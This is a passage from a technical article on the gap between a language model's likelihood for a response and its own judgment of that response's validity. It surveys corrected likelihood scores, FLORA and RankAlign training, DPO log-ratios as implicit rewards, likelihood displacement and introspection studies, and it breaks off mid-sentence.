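Rodriguez and colleagues, whose 2026 paper contains the noble gas example, worked out how the two scores should be related if a model were perfectly consistent. They imagine an agent that considers every possible list v of valid responses to a prompt x. One list might contain all seven noble gases, while another leaves out oganesson or mistakenly includes hydrogen. The agent doesn't know which list is right, so it gives each a probability p(v | x).

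As a validator, the agent accepts a response y with a probability equal to the total probability of the lists that contain it:

p_V(y | x) = Σ p(v | x).

As a generator, it draws a list at random according to these probabilities and then picks one response from that list. Let π(y | v, x) be the probability that it picks y. This is zero if y isn't on the list, because the agent never gives an answer that it believes to be wrong. The probability of generating y is therefore

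p_G(y | x) = Σ p(v | x) × π(y | v, x),

where both sums run over the lists that contain y. Dividing the second sum by the first gives a weighted average of π over those lists. This average, c(y | x), is the expected chance that the agent chooses y if y is valid. So

p_G(y | x) = p_V(y | x) × c(y | x),

or, in logarithms,

log p_G(y | x) = log p_V(y | x) + log c(y | x).

The table applies this to the request to name a noble gas, with invented numbers.

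| Response | Judged validity | Chance of choosing it if valid | Generation probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helium | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.495 | −0.7 |
| oganesson | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | −7.0 |
| hydrogen | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 | −4.2 |

The agent is confident that oganesson is a noble gas and almost sure that hydrogen isn't. It is still about 17 times as likely to answer "hydrogen", because hydrogen would be a popular choice if it were valid. The agent is consistent, but it assigns a higher likelihood to a response it rejects than to one it accepts.

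Endorsement can also add only a little to a likelihood score under this formula. If the choice chance stays fixed, raising judged validity from 0.5 to 0.99 adds only ln(0.99/0.5) ≈ 0.7 nats, and raising it from 0.01 to 0.99 adds ln 99 ≈ 4.6 nats. Long responses can differ by tens of nats because of their length and wording alone. Even the two GPT-2 continuations about the Atlanta Falcons, which were about equally long, differed by 60 nats.

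Likelihood is more sensitive to degrees of rejection. Lowering judged validity from 0.01 to 0.0001 subtracts another 4.6 nats from the log-likelihood, which can keep falling without limit as judged validity approaches zero. An extremely low likelihood could come from firm rejection or from a tiny choice chance, and the likelihood alone doesn't show which.

For an ideal agent, an answer's judged validity can't be lower than its generation probability, because the choice chance can't exceed 1. An agent that answers "Canberra" 63% of the time must accept that answer with a probability of at least 0.63. The same applies to the combined probability of all the wordings of an answer. But this minimum gives almost no information about a long response, whose probability is usually close to zero. An inconsistent model can also break the rule, like the invented model that answered "Sydney" more often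 than it would accept that answer.

To isolate the verdict, one would have to remove the choice chance from the score. Rodriguez and colleagues do this approximately by imagining that someone asks the same agent for a wrong answer. It then picks a response that isn't on its list, so the probability of generating y is

p_G′(y | x) = [1 − p_V(y | x)] × c′(y | x),

where c′ is the expected chance of choosing y as a wrong answer if y is invalid. Dividing the first result by this one and taking logarithms gives

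log [p_V / (1 − p_V)] = log p_G − log p_G′ + log r, with r = c′/c.

The left side is the validator log-odds. If r is close to 1, its logarithm is close to zero, and the difference between the two log-probabilities on the right should match the left side. A long or unusual response is improbable under both prompts, so much of the effect of length and wording cancels in the difference. PMI is similar but uses no prompt in place of the prompt for a wrong answer.

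Rodriguez and colleagues neglect r because they assume both choice probabilities mostly reflect how common a response is in general. They acknowledge that they can't check this, because r is impractical to estimate even in simple cases. But r could easily be far from 1. There are only seven noble gases but countless wrong answers, so an agent might choose helium half the time if helium is a valid answer but only 1% of the time if it isn't. Then r would be 0.02 and its logarithm −3.9.

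An error of this kind is harmless if it is the same for every response to a prompt, because it shifts all the scores equally. It matters when r differs between responses, as it would for a response that comes to mind readily as a right answer but seldom as a wrong one. Actual models add another source of error because developers rarely train them to give wrong answers on request, so their probabilities under such a prompt may be a poor substitute for p_G′.

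### Raw and corrected likelihood against the verdict

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the raw score and both corrections on three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), writing Python functions (HumanEval) and naming members of a category, such as fruit. For each prompt, they measured how well each score separated correct from incorrect responses and how strongly it correlated with the validator log-odds. They then averaged the results over prompts, so these are within-prompt comparisons, unlike the *RankAlign* figures.

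The model was Gemma-4-31b-it for HumanEval and Gemma-2-9b-it for the other two tasks, both before any further training. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC, then the correlation with the validator.

| Score | IFEval | HumanEval | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-probability | 57.5%, 0.16 | 65.7%, 0.34 | 66.9%, 0.32 |
| PMI | 81.0%, 0.44 | 72.9%, 0.22 | 77.7%, 0.50 |
| Subtracting the wrong-answer score | 64.5%, 0.25 | 71.1%, 0.39 | 81.2%, 0.48 |
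| Validator log-odds | 78.4% | 90.8% | 94.9% |

On IFEval, the raw score was only slightly better than guessing and correlated weakly with the verdict. PMI made it about as accurate as the validator. For the request to write an email with ten placeholders, where the raw score did worse than guessing, PMI raised the AUROC to 85% and the correlation to 0.64. The size of the average gain is less certain than the table suggests, because the paper elsewhere gives 78.2% and 0.36 for what appears to be the same comparison.

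The paper's summary states that both corrections improve both measures on every task, but on HumanEval, PMI lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22 while raising the AUROC. The two measures can move in opposite directions because the AUROC depends on whether the code works, while the correlation depends on whether the model judges it correct. If PMI gives a higher score to working code that the validator wrongly rejects, the score becomes a better guide to correctness but a worse guide to endorsement. Subtracting the wrong-answer score improved both measures on all three tasks, although it helped much less than PMI did on IFEval.

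The best correlation in the table is 0.50, so a straight line fitted to one score accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other.

The models scored fixed sets of responses, mostly written by other models. GPT-4o mini wrote the IFEval responses, and 12 models wrote the HumanEval solutions. Rodriguez and colleagues chose this setup to test responses that a model would seldom produce. It resembles using a model to grade someone else's work, but it may exaggerate the gap for responses that the model would write itself.

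The researchers also changed the variable names in every correct HumanEval solution to uppercase, to create code that was correct but unlikely. In one of their examples, the task is to compute a fingerprint of a piece of text with a standard library. The correct solution stores an intermediate result in a variable named HASH_OBJECT. The incorrect one uses an ordinary lowercase name but leaves out the line that imports the library. The odd name lowers the likelihood of the correct solution, and the missing line raises the likelihood of the incorrect one by making it shorter. Raw likelihood would probably do better on unaltered code, and the corrections might help less.

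The selection of models and tasks also favors the validator, because Rodriguez and colleagues kept only combinations in which its AUROC was above 65%. This excluded Gemma-2-9b-it from HumanEval. Two test sets were also small, with 20 prompts for IFEval and ten categories for the third task.

### Training likelihood and verdict to agree

If the two scores disagree, training can move either one. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues mainly moved the validator score. For each pair of question–answer items, they trained the model to give a higher probability of "Yes" to the item with the higher generator score. On the category task, this raised the overall correlation between Gemma-2-2B's two scores from 0.76 to 0.94. The correlation rose to 0.88 among correct items and 0.89 among incorrect ones.

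Training the validator to match the generator's likelihoods can make the two scores agree more closely while both become less accurate, because the validator also learns the likelihoods' mistakes. The validator's AUROC on the category task fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. On trivia questions, the trained validator accepted 39.8% of right answers, down from 63.7%, and the generator became much less likely to rank the right answer near the top.

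FLORA, the method in the 2026 paper, instead changes the generator to agree with the validator. Given two responses to the same prompt, it trains the model to assign a higher corrected likelihood to the one the validator prefers. For some examples, it also uses labels that show whether a response is correct. It discards pairs in which a label contradicts the validator's preference, and uses the labels to train the model directly as both generator and validator.

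The table compares several training methods on the same models and tasks as before. Each cell again gives the AUROC of the generator score and its correlation with the validator. For every method, Rodriguez and colleagues evaluated the generator with the correction that worked best on each task.

| Training | IFEval | HumanEval | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2%, 0.36 | 72.9%, 0.22 | 81.2%, 0.48 |
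| Labels only | 74.4%, 0.30 | 84.5%, 0.29 | 88.1%, 0.64 |
| RankAlign's ranking objective | 74.9%, 0.30 | 86.9%, 0.41 | 91.6%, 0.75 |
| FLORA with PMI | 85.1%, 0.63 | 92.2%, 0.67 | 92.5%, 0.74 |
| FLORA with the wrong-answer prompt | 60.8%, 0.34 | 94.2%, 0.76 | 92.3%, 0.72 |

FLORA made likelihood agree much more closely with the validator's verdict on IFEval and HumanEval, but its advantage over RankAlign's objective on categories was small. The closer agreement came mainly from changes in the generator, since the validator's AUROC changed by at most about 3 percentage points. The correction contributed to this result, as training on raw log-probabilities but still evaluating with a correction lowered the generator's AUROC to 78.5% on IFEval and 87.9% on HumanEval.

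The choice of correction can matter as much as the decision to train. On IFEval, the version of FLORA that used the wrong-answer prompt left the generator with a lower AUROC than it had without training. With another model, Qwen-3.5-9B, training on labels alone gave the best AUROC on HumanEval, 94.1%, compared with 88.9% for the better version of FLORA.

The uppercase variable names make the HumanEval gains hard to interpret. Only the correct solutions had them, so a model could have learned to favor uppercase names instead of working code. This could explain why training on labels raised Qwen's AUROC from 65.7% to 94.1%. The IFEval and category results don't have this problem.

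Rodriguez and colleagues also did not show that FLORA improves the answers a model gives when it always takes the most probable next token. The method reorders a fixed set of responses, many of them improbable, and the most probable response could stay the same.

### Answers that a model recognizes but seldom gives

The noble gas example concerns valid answers that an agent has no particular reason to choose. A more surprising case is a question with a single right answer that a model hardly ever produces but can still pick out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues looked for such cases in *Inside-Out* (2025), using about 1,700 questions on four topics: who someone married, who made a product, which label a musician recorded for and who wrote a book.

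The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the true answer if it was not among them. A language model then marked each answer as right or wrong. For each question, they calculated the share of right–wrong pairs in which a score ranked the right answer higher, which is essentially a within-prompt AUROC.

The researchers compared four scores. The first was the answer's probability, and the second was the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The third was the probability that the model answers "True" when shown the question and answer and asked whether the answer is correct, which is close to endorsement as defined here. The fourth came from a probe, a simple classifier they trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations.

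The probability of "True" beat both likelihood scores for every model and topic. The probe did better still, with an average relative gain of 40% over the best of the other three scores. The gain ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. The table gives Gemma's scores for a question that asks what company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

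| Answer | Correct? | Probability | P("True") | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | near 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | near 0 | near 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | near 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but when asked whether the answer was correct, it accepted it with a probability of 0.98. This is a clear case of high endorsement with negligible likelihood. But the model also accepted the wrong answers "BMW" and "BMW Group", and its verdicts were only somewhat better than likelihood at telling right from wrong. They ranked five of the eight right–wrong pairs correctly, compared with three for likelihood and all eight for the probe.

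For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. An answer with a 0.3% probability would appear at least once in that many samples about 95% of the time, so these answers were probably less likely than that. Gekhman and colleagues describe such cases as perfect knowledge that the model fails to express.

However, the probe learned to predict correctness from the activations by training on about 2,000 other questions with known answers. Its success shows that the activations contain information about which answer is right, but not that the model would endorse that answer if asked.

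Using likelihood or the probe to choose among sampled answers improved accuracy only slightly. Always taking the most probable next token gave the right answer to 21.2% of questions. Choosing the most probable sampled answer raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. Accuracy with the probe would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had been added whenever the samples lacked it, so one obstacle was that the samples lacked some correct answers that the probe would have scored highest.

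Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, traced many such failures to the first token. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. Across 16 open-weight models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. In checks on one model, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy.

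By the chain rule, a sequence's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it, so one unlikely token can make a whole answer unlikely. Suppose a right answer has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.001 and the second, given the first, a probability of 0.95. The answer's log-probability is −6.96 nats, of which −6.91 comes from the first token. A reader who sees only the total might wrongly conclude that the model assigns both tokens a low probability.

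A first token can also give away part of the answer. The cue helped more when the token covered more characters, and less in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. To separate recognition from hinting, Sok and colleagues compared right and wrong first tokens that had similar prior probabilities and led to the same type of answer. Even when the right token was not among the model's top choices, the model continued it more confidently than the wrong one. This confidence is still a measure of likelihood, not a judgment that the answer is correct, but it suggests that the model had some information about the right answer that its first-token probability did not reflect.

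Other work supports the view that models know more facts than they readily produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the strongest ones failed mainly at recalling facts, not at storing them. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that letting a model reason first brings out correct answers it would otherwise almost never reach, even for questions that need no reasoning steps. Reward training can produce a similar but lasting improvement. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), rewarding a model for its own rare correct answers makes it give them reliably without teaching it new facts. An answer's likelihood can therefore rise sharply while the model's knowledge hardly changes.

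### How the gap changes with training and scale

To study how the gap develops, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts that models could not have learned earlier, such as the cure for a fictional disease. They worded each fact in ten different ways and trained eight open-weight models from four families on these statements alone. They regularly tested whether the models could give the answer, accept it when asked, and reject a wrong one.

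The models learned to verify facts before they could produce them. For a time, their verification accuracy was well above chance while their generation accuracy was near zero. In most cases generation then caught up, although one small model kept a gap throughout. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation accuracy collapsed quickly, while verification accuracy declined more slowly and leveled off higher.

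In the most revealing test, models were trained on a new answer to a factual question. They almost stopped giving the old answer, but when asked, they accepted both answers as correct. The training included no statement that the old answer was now wrong. Because answers compete for probability during generation, learning the new answer could reduce the old one's probability without changing whether the models judged it correct. A drop in how often a model gives an answer is therefore poor evidence that the model has come to reject it.

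Davidson and colleagues found similar patterns in commercial models. When asked for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When shown possible scores, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. More reasoning effort did not close the gap between generating scores and judging them.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right but almost never produces a correct score. A model that knew the answers to 68% of the yes/no questions and flipped a coin on the rest would get 84% right, which is the average of 80% and 88%. On that assumption, the gap between generation and verification is 18 percentage points instead of 34.

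On hard problems, a model may verify an answer by checking the reasoning instead of recognizing a fact. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, gave several models 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many fields, and had each model judge the others' answers. From o3-mini to o4-mini to o3, three OpenAI reasoning models from early 2025, accuracy at judging answers rose faster than accuracy at giving them. o3, the strongest of the three, answered about 20% of the questions correctly and judged about 65% of answers correctly.

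This result is weaker than it looks, because most of the answers were wrong, and a judge that rejected more answers would score higher even if it were no better at telling right from wrong ones. In a related test with 500 answers, o3-mini was right in 24.0% of its verdicts and o3 in 58.1%. The paper's figures imply that only 65 of the answers were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right 87% of the time.

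Averaging a judge's accuracy on correct answers with its accuracy on incorrect ones removes the advantage of strictness. The same figures give an average of about 55% for o3-mini and 67% for o3, compared with 50% for guessing. The stronger model was the better judge, but by far less than the difference in raw accuracy suggests.

The abilities to answer questions and to judge answers also don't always improve together. When Nie and colleagues added two more models, the trend became noisier. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3 but was worse at judging answers when given a simple prompt.

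## What the change from a reference model reveals

After preference or reward training, another way to separate a response's content from its length and wording is to score the response with both the trained model and the reference model it started from. The change in likelihood should reflect what the training rewarded.

### A reward inside a ratio

In the ideal result of penalized reward training, each response's new probability is its reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

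r(x, y) = β × log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses. Suppose two wordings of an answer have the same reward, but the reference model assigns one of them a probability 1,000 times lower. After ideal training, that wording is still 1,000 times less probable, but both wordings have the same ratio. Length, odd phrasing and awkward tokenization lower a response's probability under both models, so their effects largely cancel in the ratio. Ratios for different prompts are not comparable, because Z(x) varies with the prompt.

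Developers use this formula in direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Instead of first fitting a separate reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, DPO trains the language model on the pairs directly. It assumes that a person prefers response y_w to response y_l with probability σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Replacing each reward with its log-ratio cancels Z(x) and leaves a loss that depends only on the two models' likelihoods:

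loss = −log σ(β × [log π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, points out that DPO still involves reward modeling, because the log-ratio acts as an implicit reward model. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that every pair starts with a margin of zero, because the trained model and the reference model are identical when training begins. The ratio therefore measures only what training changed. If the reference model already answered "Canberra" reliably and training didn't change that, the ratio would show no preference for "Canberra", however firmly the model accepts it when asked.

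### A preferred response that stays less likely

Suppose the reference model gives a careful answer a probability of 0.0001 and a glib one 0.05. The careful answer earns a reward of 1, all other responses earn 0, and β is 0.25. Ideal training then has this effect:

| Response | Reference probability | Trained probability | Trained log-probability | β × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (preferred) | 0.0001 | 0.0054 | −5.2 | 1.00 |
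| Glib (rejected) | 0.0500 | 0.0497 | −3.0 | 0.00 |

The careful answer becomes 54 times as probable as before but is still only about a ninth as probable as the glib one. The log-ratio recovers the difference in reward, even though likelihood ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition. The preferred response ends up more likely only if the reward difference divided by β is larger than the rejected response's original lead in log-probability. Here the reward difference divided by β is 4 and the original lead is ln 500, or about 6.2, so the rejected response remains more likely.

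Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and ordinary reward training have the same objective only if every pair meets this condition. Their algebra doesn't seem to require that. DPO's derivation uses differences in reward, which the log-ratios give correctly in the example even though the likelihoods are in the wrong order. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that ideal reward training leaves the rejected response more likely in such cases. They have a better-founded practical concern that DPO may stop making much progress before the order reverses, because the training signal from a pair weakens as its margin grows. They propose adding a constraint that pushes the preferred response above the rejected one.

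### How often likelihood ranks the preferred response first

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response at least as high a likelihood as the rejected one. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

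On one of these datasets, four chat models with about 7 billion parameters ranked 53% to 54% of pairs correctly by mean log-probability and 40% to 42% by total log-probability. Ranking by total did worse than guessing, probably because people tend to prefer longer responses. The models are from 2023 and 2024, so these figures may not apply to current models.

To find out how much of the failure was unavoidable, Chen and colleagues calculated what perfect training would achieve. If a share a of raters prefers y_w to y_l, the ideal model satisfies

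π*(y_w | x)/π*(y_l | x) = π_ref(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) × [a/(1 − a)]^(1/β).

A reward difference of 1, as in the example, means that 73% of raters prefer the careful answer. The odds are 2.72 to 1, and raising them to the fourth power gives a factor of 54.6, which is too small to overcome a ratio of 1 to 500. About 83% of raters would have to prefer the careful answer to overcome that ratio. The idealized ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which the right side of the formula exceeds 1.

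For the same four models, the median idealized accuracy over a range of β values was 93% to 99% with totals and 73% to 98% with means. The actual accuracies were 19 to 59 percentage points lower. The idealized figures may be somewhat too high, because the formula needs the true share of raters who prefer each response, and a few raters who happen to agree can make a preference look nearly unanimous. Even so, most of the failure came from how training works in practice rather than from the objective's optimum.

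The reference model's mistakes explain this. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model favors the rejected response by c nats, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once its loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βc). In the example, the threshold is 0.19. The loss starts at 0.69 and would be 0.31 at the probabilities in the table, so it can fall by more than half while the model still ranks the rejected response higher.

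The researchers then trained three models with DPO. For the one they describe in most detail, Pythia 2.8B, the loss kept falling, but when the model performed best on held-out data, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it originally ranked wrongly. Training mostly widened the margin on pairs already in the right order.

Ranking accuracy is also an unreliable guide to how well a model writes. Early in Pythia's training, ranking accuracy and win rate (how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's responses to a baseline's) rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

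*AgenticGen* (2026) reports a more recent measurement, from a system that plans and drafts video advertisements. In each of its preference pairs, the preferred response is the one that led to better business results. Before DPO, the model's sequence likelihood ordered 50.2% of pairs correctly, no better than guessing. After DPO, the log-ratio ordered 57.4% correctly. Both the model and the score changed between the two measurements. The paper doesn't report how well the trained model's likelihood alone ordered the pairs, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from using the ratio.

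### The trade-off between reward and earlier likelihood

As described earlier, Tan and colleagues show that among large samples of a trained model's responses, those with a higher average reward have a lower average likelihood under the reference model. Their argument depends on the average log-probability under the trained model being nearly the same in every such sample, and Chebyshev's inequality gives the sample size this requires. The chance that this average differs from its expected value by more than ε is at most V/(Nε²), where N is the number of responses and V is the variance of a single response's log-probability. If a single response's log-probability has a standard deviation of 20 nats, the average over 10,000 responses is off by more than 1 nat at most 4% of the time.

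An individual response, however, can have both a high reward and a high reference likelihood, because the trained model's log-probability varies from one response to the next. Tan and colleagues collected responses to 1,000 prompts under 25 sampling settings from a version of Llama 2 7B trained on human preferences. Reward and reference likelihood had a rank correlation of +0.38 across individual responses, but their averages over large sets of responses had a correlation of −0.93. Higher temperatures produced sets with lower likelihood and higher reward.

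This reversal is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship between individual items reverses when you compare groups of items. The researchers also reproduced it with 1,000 artificial strings whose probabilities they could set. The −0.93 is less precise than it looks, because they created 50,000 sets by resampling just 25 collections of responses. But the result shows that someone who compares two batches of a model's output by their average likelihood under the earlier model could pick the batch with the lower reward, even if likelier individual responses tend to be better.

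### When preferred responses lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between two responses, so the loss can fall while both responses become less likely. If the preferred response's log-likelihood drops from −40 to −45 nats and the rejected one's from −42 to −60, the margin grows by 13 nats. Someone who saw only the first drop might wrongly conclude that training had discouraged the preferred response.

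Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They produced it with a single prompt and one-token responses, using questions about whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, on average over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved to variants such as "yes".

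A model scores each candidate for the next token by comparing its internal state with that token's vector. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state along the difference between their vectors. Much of what the two words have in common cancels in that difference, so the move may raise the score of "Yes" more than that of "No". For longer responses, displacement also depends on how similar the model's internal states are as it reads the two responses.

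The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Leaving out the pairs whose two responses produced the most similar internal states prevented the drop. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* monitors for displacement by tracking how each response's log-likelihood changes during training, and it tests a version of DPO that rescales the training signals from preferred and rejected responses separately.

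Displacement also limits what the log-ratio can reveal. In the OLMo example, "Yes" would have a large positive log-ratio, as if someone had rewarded it, although "No" was the preferred response in the only training pair. Any change in a model's probabilities corresponds to some reward under the formula, but that reward need not be the one the raters intended.

### The ratio as a judge

The log-ratio can sometimes separate correct responses from incorrect ones even when the model can't write a correct one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained Pythia-1B on pairs of routes through a network. The preferred route in each pair was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point once and returns to the start. On new networks, the log-ratio was higher for the correct route 99.3% of the time, but the model never generated a correct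 route.

Under the formula, training needs to raise the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most exp(δ/β) to give them a reward advantage of δ. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so an answer with a starting probability of 10⁻³⁰ can gain the full advantage and still have almost no chance of appearing.

On most preference data, the ratio ranks responses less accurately than an explicit reward model, which converts a language model's internal representation of a response into a single number. Razin and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward model, starting both from the same six language models and training them on the same pairs with the same loss. The table gives the average share of new pairs that each ranked correctly.

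| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | similar math | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The researchers attribute the ratio's failures to its dependence on particular tokens. Training an explicit reward model to score a response highly also raises the reward of other responses with similar internal representations, whatever their wording. The log-ratio rises reliably only for responses that share tokens with the preferred one. Making one token more likely takes probability away from alternatives that could fill the same position, so the reward of a response that uses one of those alternatives can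 fall even if it means the same thing. Subtracting the reference likelihood removes the competition between wordings that existed before training, but not the competition that training adds.

In a simpler experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. The explicit models also ranked paraphrases perfectly, but the log-ratio was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so training had pushed the ratio in the wrong direction for new wordings.

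The researchers also tested a third kind of reward model, which scores a response by the probability that the language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the response is good. Their main conclusions about explicit models also held for this kind. This suggests that a trained verdict carries over to new wordings better than a log-ratio does, although it doesn't show how closely either matches the verdict of a model without that training. After training on chat, however, the log-ratio did better than explicit models on math and code, and the paper does not establish why.

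*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, reports an even weaker result. The log-ratio from a DPO-trained version of Tulu 3 8B ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 61.9% to 70.0% for four explicit reward models of similar size. This comparison is less controlled than the one by Razin and colleagues because the models had different training data, but in both, the log-ratio was less accurate than explicit reward models.

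### Rewards read from any language model

Some methods drop the reference model to save memory. According to *ξ-DPO* (2026), simply removing it from DPO creates an imbalance between preferred and rejected responses. SimPO addresses this by using β times the mean log-probability as the reward. The reward is then likelihood itself again, and it has the weaknesses of dividing by length.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, go further and argue that every model trained to predict text already contains a reward function. They treat the people who wrote the training text as experts whose choices are close to optimal for some unknown reward, and ask which reward best explains those choices. Their answer is

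r(x, y) = α × log π(y | x) + V(x),

where α is a positive constant and V(x) depends only on the prompt. For responses to the same prompt, this reward ranks them exactly as sequence likelihood does.

The proof depends on treating the writers as experts, so a common mistake such as "Sydney" also receives a high reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on its own reward could reinforce false or harmful patterns from its training data.

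Their experiments look more favorable. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, their score from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ranked 70.2% of pairs correctly without extra training. The best of four trained reward models got 70.1%, and Qwen's own "Yes" or "No" verdict got 64.6%. The score's lead came from chat, where it was right on 84.7% of pairs and no trained model exceeded 71.2%. At least one trained model did better on math, code and safety. On the pairs the benchmark classes as hard, the score was right 49.4% of the time and the verdict 57.8%.

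However, the score in these tests differed from sequence likelihood. Li and colleagues gave each token about 7% less weight than the one before, down to a minimum of 3%, reached after about 50 tokens. The result therefore depends heavily on how a response begins, and much less on its length. With unequal weights, the terms that would otherwise add up to V(x) also no longer cancel. So the benchmark supports a particular score built from the model's outputs, but it doesn't show that the plain log-probability performs equally well.

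They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a similar score as the reward, and its average on five math tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. Before this training, the model drifts into Python code and made-up output in the example they print, so part of the gain may come from tidier answers. Without the weighting, this reward would be the log-probability itself, which caused the collapse to short outputs in Mittal and colleagues' experiments.

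Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, applied the log-ratio to models that were not trained from one another. For almost any two models, the formula gives a reward that would turn the first into the second. They used it to compare Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B on one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, with higher scores favoring Llama. "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored second-lowest, above only a Markdown formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in each of 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models.

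Explicit reward models built on the two families differ in the same way. The Llama-based ones rank words about achievement higher than the Gemma-based ones do, and the Gemma-based ones rank words about relationships higher. This is evidence that a model's probabilities contain preferences that can persist through later training. But the formatting symbol's extreme score shows that the ratio also reflects differences in style.

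The raw log-ratio is unstable for tokens that neither model is likely to write. A token whose probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ gains 6.9 nats, while one that rises from 0.2 to 0.6 gains only 1.1. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities, which reduces the first score to almost nothing and the second to 0.44. In a test where they trained a model to favor ten words about authority, this weighted score detected the change best. The weighting makes the score depend on likelihood again, so it can show how two models' behavior differs but is little use for judging a response that neither would produce.

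## Whether asking the model settles what it endorses

A model's verdict is also a prediction made from a prompt, and it can change with the wording of the question, the style of the response and any preceding text. When the verdict conflicts with the model's likelihood, the verdict is therefore not necessarily the model's real opinion.

### Asking about a sentence and measuring its probability

Linguists who want to know whether a model has learned a rule of grammar can compare its probabilities for a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, or they can ask it which sentence is better. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on three Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In their simplest task, they measured the probability a model gave to a particular next word after a phrase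 such as "The keys to the cabinet". They also asked the model what word is most likely to come next and measured the probability of the same word in its reply.

If a model could report its own predictions, asking it for them would give the same numbers as measuring its probabilities directly. In Hu and Levy's tests the numbers differed, and the direct probabilities were nearly always at least as accurate as the model's answers. The two methods also agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. They concluded that a wrong answer to such a question doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

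Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, reasoned that if a model can introspect, its answers about sentences should follow its own probabilities more closely than they follow those of another model with nearly the same knowledge. They tested this on 21 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, including versions of the same OLMo model that differ only in their random starting point.

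For each pair of sentences S₁ and S₂, a model's direct preference is log P(S₁) − log P(S₂). For the prompted preference, the researchers used eight prompts, some of which asked which sentence was better, with "1" or "2" as the answer. They asked in both orders. If p₁ is the prompt that lists S₁ first and p₂ the one that lists it second, the prompted preference is

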